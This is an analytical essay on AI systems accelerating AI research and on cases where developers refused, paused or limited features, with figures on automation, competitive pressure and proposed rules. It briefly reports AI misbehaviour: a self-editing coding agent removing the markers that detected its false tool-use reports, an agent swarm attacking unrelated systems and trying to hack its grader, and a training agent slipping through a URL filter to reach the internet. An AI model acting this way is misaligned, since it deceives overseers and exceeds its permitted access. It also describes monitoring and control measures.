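In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that rewrites programs. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve made a piece of the code that Google uses to train Gemini 23 percent faster. That code accounts for only a small part of training, so the total training time fell by 1 percent. Google would need 69 successive savings of 1 percent to halve the training time.

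In the same month, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI published the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for most real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on programming problems. It also keeps many of its weaker versions, because a version that scores badly sometimes leads to a good one.

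| System | What it improved | Result | What people fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search (2016) | The layout of an image classifier | 3.65% error, against 3.74% for the best comparable human design | The building blocks |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Code for training Gemini | 1% less training time | The program and the test |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Scheduling in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | The program and the test |
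| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own harness | From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software | The language model and the test |

People chose the goal every time, so these are all examples of delegated research. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the software around its language model. This kind of loop can also go wrong. When the developers scored the system on whether it stopped falsely reporting that it had used its tools, one version removed the markers they used to detect the false reports.

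### How much research AI does now

By 2026 researchers at the leading companies were giving general coding agents far more varied work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

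The success rate was 79 percent for watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to hand over the tasks agents are good at, the success rate would have risen even without better agents.

People still make most of the choices. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, high-level planning made up a minimal share. Researchers the company interviewed complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that the coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

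Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research AI performs, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads" a task, doing most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

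Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. If the grader tends to overstate automation, 26 percent may be too high, but the steep rise since February is harder to dismiss if Anthropic graded both months the same way.

### How much faster research has become

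Agents could do a large share of the work without making models improve faster, if most of that work is unimportant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore looks at the models, and estimates that Anthropic was improving them on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

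METR's central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. People who see only public models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

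Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redaction makes the estimate hard for outsiders to check. It also suggests that Anthropic expects rivals to copy whatever works, as Dafoe's theory predicts.

Reasoning models could also explain part of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so it had none for roughly the first 11 of METR's 19 baseline months. If its progress had doubled in speed that February and then stayed constant, it would now look about 1.4 times as fast as the baseline average, even if AI had not helped with the research. Reasoning models alone therefore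 probably don't explain the full factor of 1.9.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Models improve because companies use more computing and because researchers find methods that use it better. If each used to account for half of the progress, and computing keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If methods used to account for two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimate.

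Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that computing power matters as much as the researchers' own work, so if it stays fixed, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of their work. To make discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast, they must work 4 to 9 times as fast. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so she guesses that researchers would need to work about 10 times as fast.

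Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, but this is weak confirmation because people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by 19 percent. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

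METR's Kwa (2026) avoids opinion surveys by starting from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as before, so his estimate is too high if agents write more lines to do the same job. These methods give different estimates of the effect, but they all suggest that AI has made researchers much faster.

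METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimates that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. They expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to do better research with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, so it does not imply that this outcome is inevitable.

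### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI plausibly explains the increase.

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the best estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the company exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, but the possible error is too large to distinguish that from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed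 a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In early November Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it was not relying on observations of current models. Cotra thinks the observed progress was already enough.

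Counting expectations is sensible because if a threshold requires proof, it can be triggered too late, as in Collingridge's dilemma. But it also gives the company a lot of discretion over when to declare the threshold met. In August, Anthropic's estimate was just under 2 and its models were improving quickly, so it could reasonably have expected to pass 2 within months. It declared the threshold met only after METR had published its assessment.

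### A goal and a by-product

The companies chose to pursue automated research. OpenAI set dates for its research intern and its automated researcher. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also paid for the work and measured the results. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost four times as much in October as in mid-August.

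OpenAI says that automated research could make AI cheaper and help solve alignment, but that these benefits do not make rapid self-improvement "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It also says that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the weekend OpenAI announced its progress, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI can consistently continue this research while calling for a slowdown if its leaders think that a company that stops alone will be overtaken.

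But research ability is also a by-product of the coding skill that customers pay for, so the companies might have reached a similar position without setting a goal. OpenAI's researchers use Codex and Anthropic's use Claude Code, and both companies sell these programs to ordinary programmers. In 2026, attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them, without anyone needing to build a special artificial researcher.

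AI agents have not gained every research skill by becoming good at coding. If they had, their success rates might be closer than 79 and 25 percent, although the tasks may also differ in difficulty. The agents' weak judgement suggests that a company that wants AI to choose its own research may still have to train it specifically for that. This would be a separate decision, and the company could decide against it. However, Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra is a warning that the ability to come up with good ideas may also turn out to be a by-product of general coding skill.

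Even then, a developer can decide who uses its agents for research, with how much computing, and who has to approve the work.

### What it would cost to refuse

A company could stop its own researchers from using its models. But if AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, the company would then need about 20 months to do what now takes a year. After a year, it would be where a rival that kept using AI had been five months earlier. It would lose customers to that rival unless it had some other advantage. In the two-company example, both companies adopt AI in this situation.

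Its staff would probably resist as well. When OpenAI asked staff what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best coding agents, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing or 40 percent of its people. Safety research would also suffer unless the company exempted it. An exemption would be hard to enforce, because safety and capabilities researchers often need the same code, and a method that makes training more reliable may help both.

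A limit on the computing power for AI-run research would be easier to measure, but it would work only if it covered every model. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models to more secure computers. Over the following week, the number of processors allocated to those models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the loss. The smaller percentage increase could offset most of the loss because the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many processors.

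The company would also have to define AI-run research. If the limit applied wherever AI is at least a collaborator, it would cover nearly everything Anthropic does. A limit on tasks that AI leads would cover much less, but researchers could get around it by involving themselves slightly more. Whatever the definition, the company could use the processors freed by the limit to serve paying customers, so in the short run it would lose less than the size of the limit suggests.

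Human approval can take very little work or an enormous amount, depending on what people have to approve. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. If a person spent ten seconds on each, the company would need about 17,000 full-time reviewers. Instead, an automatic monitor checks actions in advance and blocks about one in 47,000. Other software reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so most serious go to a person.

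Approving whole experiments would take far less effort, and approving major training runs would take even less. According to OpenAI, people there already decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But a manager who approves a training run has to understand the research behind it, and agents can produce research faster than people can check it. OpenAI ran into this problem when it released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. If a similar error got into the safety tests for a new model, the company might not find it until the model was in use.

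Self-directed research by AI would be the easiest kind to refuse, because companies hardly use it yet. They would give up future speed, but no staff would have to relearn an old way of working. AI assistance is much harder to give up, now that nearly all research at Anthropic involves AI. Hughes would expect this difference, because he argued that technologies become harder to change as people build their work around them.

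### The Beijing red line

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao proposed almost exactly this refusal. They signed a statement of red lines for AI, one of which was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". They specified that this included creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

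The statement was not binding. That May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below them. Each company could choose its own thresholds. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, many of them scientists, called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, governments had not reached an agreement.

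Companies have ended up with thresholds that differ from the Beijing line, which depends on whether people approve and take part. Anthropic's depends on how fast AI makes progress, so a company can cross it without crossing the Beijing line. Claude went from leading less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research to leading 26 percent, but a person supervised all of that work, so the company could argue that it had stayed within the Beijing line.

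Companies could also follow the wording of the line without serving its purpose. If agents chose the experiments, ran them and designed the next model, a manager who read a summary and agreed to start training would arguably have given explicit approval and assistance. A stricter rule could list decisions that people must make themselves, such as which research directions to pursue and what counts as passing a safety test, and require them to explain their reasons without relying on an agent's summary. Companies could accept such a rule fairly easily while agents still do little of the high-level planning.

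## What happened when AI developers refused or limited a feature

Companies may accept a rule while it requires little sacrifice and drop it later. Cases where a developer held back something it could have sold or used are better evidence of what happens when developers refuse a feature.

### Holding back a finished system

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It feared people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter version to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August. By the end of August two graduates of Brown University had replicated the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing and put their version online, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times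 as large. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI lost little by delaying the full release of GPT-2 for nine months, since it had no products to sell yet. It kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and charged for access, so withholding a model soon became a way to earn money. Later decisions to keep models private are therefore hard to interpret, because a company may be acting out of caution, self-interest or both.

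Anthropic finished a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up AI development. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and it had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. Its refusal had delayed public chatbots by less than a year, and Anthropic had probably lost the chance to make the best-known one. Competition ended the refusal, although nobody at Anthropic could have known in spring 2022 how popular chatbots would be.

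Google and Facebook withheld face search, which identifies a stranger from a photograph, for much longer. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, revealed in 2011 that the company had built such a system and decided not to release it. *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023), by the journalist Kashmir Hill, reports that Facebook's engineers also built prototypes, which the company kept from the public. Neither company lost customers by refusing, because no rival search engine or social network offered face search either.

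The start-up Clearview AI had no established business to protect. It collected about three billion pictures from the web, many of them from Facebook, and by early 2020 more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its face search. Google and Facebook had kept to their refusals, but the technology was built and used anyway. Their refusals may still have affected how it became available. Clearview sells mainly to the police, and in a 2022 legal settlement it agreed not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States. A free search on every phone would have affected daily life differently, though another company, PimEyes, does let the public search for faces.

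Refusal can also spread from one company to others. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM abandoned general-purpose face recognition, and within three days Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to the police. Public anger had made the product a liability for all three. In 2021 Facebook stopped recognizing faces in users' photos, although more than a third of its daily users had switched the feature on, and deleted over a billion face templates. It had recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law. This fits Hughes's view that a widely used feature is hard to remove without outside force, though the force here was one state's law.

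### Refusing a customer

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in 2026 over what a buyer could do with a model it already had. Claude was running on the US military's classified networks under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, objected to autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and he offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

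Anthropic let the department's deadline pass on 27 February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement preserved the same two limits, but the company also accepted use for all lawful purposes, so it is hard to tell from outside how much the department conceded.

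The contract was small compared with Anthropic's other revenue, but the designation threatened that revenue too because military suppliers might also have to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued in March and told the court it could lose billions of dollars. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, so Anthropic remained excluded from defence contracts while the case continued.

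Anthropic kept to its refusal at considerable risk, mainly from the customer rather than from a rival. The refusal also attracted users, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the day after Trump's order. OpenAI took the work, and the military still had a capable model. But OpenAI evidently thought it had to promise similar limits, so Anthropic's refusal may have influenced the terms of the deal.

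### Promises to stop later

In the same week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped a different commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 had required it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company instead promised regular public reports on risk, and a delay if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

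The commitment had lasted almost two and a half years without causing a pause. A promise like this doesn't restrict a company until its models approach the danger it covers, and by then the company has the most to lose by keeping it. No rival had yet taken customers from Anthropic because of the policy, so Anthropic was adapting to competition it expected, as Dafoe thinks companies do.

Microsoft has proposed limits on its own models that are still untested. In *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), THE Journal describes a draft code that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if it could complete it only by getting around a rule. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it in September, but wants a revised version to guide development from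 2027. The limits will be hard to keep when customers see a competitor's agent complete tasks that Microsoft's agent abandons.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted work on its own models at least three times in 2026, after discovering that its tests or safeguards had missed something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports the first and smallest interruption, which came after staff had begun limited internal use of a model trained to work on problems for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to act in unwanted ways, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

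The August pause followed what the industry calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be a critical cybersecurity risk. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

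OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests OpenAI may be the first leading laboratory to publicly slow a model because of cybersecurity. But OpenAI always said it would eventually release Astra, and by November its customers could use an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

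On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet. It was supposed to practise searching on a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter for web addresses and used a public chatbot. OpenAI admits, in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that its safety argument for the run had assumed this could not happen. The company stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had fixed and tested the filter. The pause ended on 1 October.

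OpenAI then broadened the restriction and no longer gives frontier models any live internet access during training, Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it.

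The August and September pauses together took about 25 days, and OpenAI still had some of the strongest public models in November, so a leading company can remain competitive after interruptions of this length. But OpenAI was repairing its safeguards, not giving up a feature, and it decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. The internet rule is more lasting, and it is easier to keep because a stored copy of the web is a fair substitute for the real one. The rule applies only to training, and the finished agents still browse the web for subscribers.

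### Anthropic's fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November until at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, it is a clearer example of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, though it began nine months after Anthropic had removed the promise that might have required such a delay.

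In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. This is one of the few refusals aimed directly at self-improvement. He also recommends that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for much stronger models and allow an agency to lengthen it.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was dismayed at how short a 14-day wait is. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, the waits would add up to 84 days. He recognises that even this overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep making progress with the previous model during each wait. If the new model would make them 20 percent faster, 14 days of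 work with the old one achieves as much as 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays progress by only 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would delay it by 15 days.

The wait would matter more if AI ever designed its own successors very quickly. If each model could build the next within days, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six, giving people a couple of months to examine each generation before it built another. The longer wait could therefore limit the pace of AI development in the situation Amodei is most worried about, while the shorter one would mostly be practice for it.

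It is unclear whether investors would have punished a longer wait. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

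### Why ordinary projects stop

The leading laboratories are unusual developers, and their pauses attract press coverage. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked more broadly at AI systems of every kind that organisations had abandoned or decided not to build. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped". Of the 143 cases they found, they discarded 52 that did not involve AI or in which the developer had only changed the system or brought it back. They then recorded the reasons given in public reports for the decision in each of the other 91.

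They also surveyed people who build or oversee AI systems, recruiting them through professional networks. Twenty-eight usable replies described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that respondents thought the organisation should have abandoned. The reasons differed greatly between the two samples. The table's last column covers only the 12 abandoned projects.

| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (12 abandoned projects) |
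|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Technical trouble, such as poor data or performance | 26 | 11 |
| Law or regulation | 38 | 1 |

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers found their cases. People report incidents when a system has harmed or angered someone, and 77 of the 91 systems were already in use when their developers abandoned them. The survey includes projects that were dropped without publicity because the data were too poor or buying a product was cheaper. It is too small to show how common each reason is, and the people who replied may not be typical.

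Few of the survey cases count as refusals, because a developer that abandons a system it cannot get to work gives up no benefit. The database cases are more relevant, but most involve organisations that retreated after complaints. Chappidi and Singh also found that abandoned systems often return. Uber stopped testing its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Several survey respondents expected to revive their projects when they had more time or staff. Whether a system stays abandoned therefore depends on whether the original obstacle is permanent, and staff shortages are usually temporary.

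### Proposals, promises and one ban

Since the summer of 2026, the people who build frontier AI have increasingly asked for rules that would cover everyone. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei borrowed the phrase for his September essay, which proposed three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

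Anthropic took the first step alone when it gave staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's in October. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. This supports Amodei's belief in a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts staff and customers and its rivals imitate it. But letting evaluators in is easy to imitate because it does not slow a company down much, and the 14-day wait will be a harder test of his belief.

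The second step may be illegal without help from Congress, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back output. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), by September members of Congress had drafted the antitrust bill that the companies wanted, but the House leadership instead scheduled a vote on who pays for electricity infrastructure. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Amodei to go ahead and slow down, and to stop pretending that he needed permission.

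In November Amodei published an outline for a law. Besides the waiting period, the law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company wants rules that keep out competitors.

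The objection has some force, because rich companies can more easily afford testing and evaluators. But a wait before using a much stronger model would mainly burden the companies at the frontier. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the warnings are sincere. Company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI at 10 percent or higher. This is a good answer to the claim that the fear is invented, but it does not settle whether a particular law would help the company that proposed it, since sincere people can still write rules that suit their own firms.

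On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of 5 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely words.

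Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he thought the measure missed much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. He also warned that it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore encourage the kind of AI that worries people most.

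On 9 November, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so some of the competitors that signatories fear most have not made these promises.

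In January, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people. xAI restricted the feature only after a public outcry and threats from several governments. Since 2 December, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, and AI-generated material showing the sexual abuse of children. A company that breaks the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

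The nudification ban has advantages that a limit on agents would lack. Few businesses depend on nudification, the victims are easy to identify, and a company that gives it up can still sell every other kind of image editing. But anonymous developers can adapt a downloaded model for nudification, and regulators will find them harder to fine than xAI.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Whom it binds |
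|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Request to the US government | Nobody |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | Proposal for a law | Nobody |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal to other companies | Nobody |
| Paris Call | Signed promise without penalties | Its signatories, by their word only |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Law in force | Companies that offer such systems in the EU |

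### Unable to stop alone, or unwilling to try

Amodei and Altman may be asking for joint rules because a company that stopped alone would accomplish nothing, or because the request excuses them from stopping. Several cases support the first explanation, which is the one they give. Graduate programmers copied GPT-2, OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding Claude back, and OpenAI took the Pentagon's business within hours. The economics blogger Decker (2026) adds in *Three Points About AI Safety* that companies can take safety measures only when they have a lead, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take greater risks. Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says this did not influence him.

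These cases are good evidence that one company's refusal rarely stops others from releasing a technology, but weaker evidence that the company could not refuse and stay competitive. Anthropic delayed Claude's release for about a year and still became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Nobody has tried a pause of several months since then, so nobody knows how long a leading laboratory could pause without falling behind.

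A company could also pause without promising to stop for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that a company stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if others do not follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone. The conditional pause would limit the company's potential losses and test whether rivals who say they would slow down mean it. Irving concedes that companies find it hard to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, so a conditional promise may be no easier to obtain than a simple pause.

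Irving was responding to an argument about "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander had argued against asking the more safety-minded companies to stop regardless of what others do. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him explaining that his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among those companies. If both fail, he wants to leave room for the safer companies to get ahead and use their lead to work on safety. Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same plan as an open race for dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side go as fast as they can. Mowshowitz argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not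 to stop.

Buterin's objection is strongest when a company never uses its lead to slow down. Each time the company nears the point where it planned to do so, its rivals may be close enough to give it a reason to postpone. Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause looks like an example, though its delay until January is some evidence to the contrary. Amodei says that "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI first, but he admits that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

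Many people outside Anthropic no longer trust it to resolve that tension. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. That range makes the statement a striking sign of distrust, but the people who want faster AI presumably did not sign it to support a pause.

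Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others think training should stop. The report relies on insiders and does not give their number. If it is right, both companies have models far beyond what they sell, so for a while they could improve their products without training anything stronger. But neither could be sure that the other had also stopped training stronger models.

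This uncertainty explains why each company wants a joint rule before stopping for long. It does not explain why Anthropic chose 14 days when its chief executive recommends at least 60, or why it could not offer 60 on condition that OpenAI did the same. Its leaders may fear that, with AI improving this fast, they would never recover from falling behind even briefly. But the claim that these companies cannot refuse alone remains partly untested until one of them makes such an offer and a rival turns it down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) starts from the same doubt. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf does not want the industry to police itself under the leadership of the company that is winning the race.

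| Refusal and stage | Cost to the developer | What rivals did | How long it lasted and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's full GPT-2, before release (2019) | Very little | Copied or surpassed it | Nine months, until copies existed and misuse had not appeared |
| Face search by Google and Facebook, before release (from 2011) | A possible product, but few customers | Clearview sold it to the police | Years; Clearview went around the refusal without ending it |
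| Anthropic's first Claude, before release (2022) | Probably the lead among consumers | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | About a year, until rivals' chatbots were public |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, before any danger arose (2023) | Nothing while it lasted | Kept developing stronger models | Almost two and a half years, until Anthropic removed it |
| Anthropic's limits on military use, during a contract (2026) | Government business, and a threat to other sales | OpenAI signed an agreement | Still in place in April, with the courts divided over the government's response |
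| OpenAI's training pause, before release (August 2026) | Delays and extra monitoring | Anthropic called for a slower pace | Two weeks, until OpenAI had tightened security |
| OpenAI's wider pause, in training and internal use (September 2026) | Eleven days of work on its strongest models | No joint pause followed | Until 1 October, after repairs |
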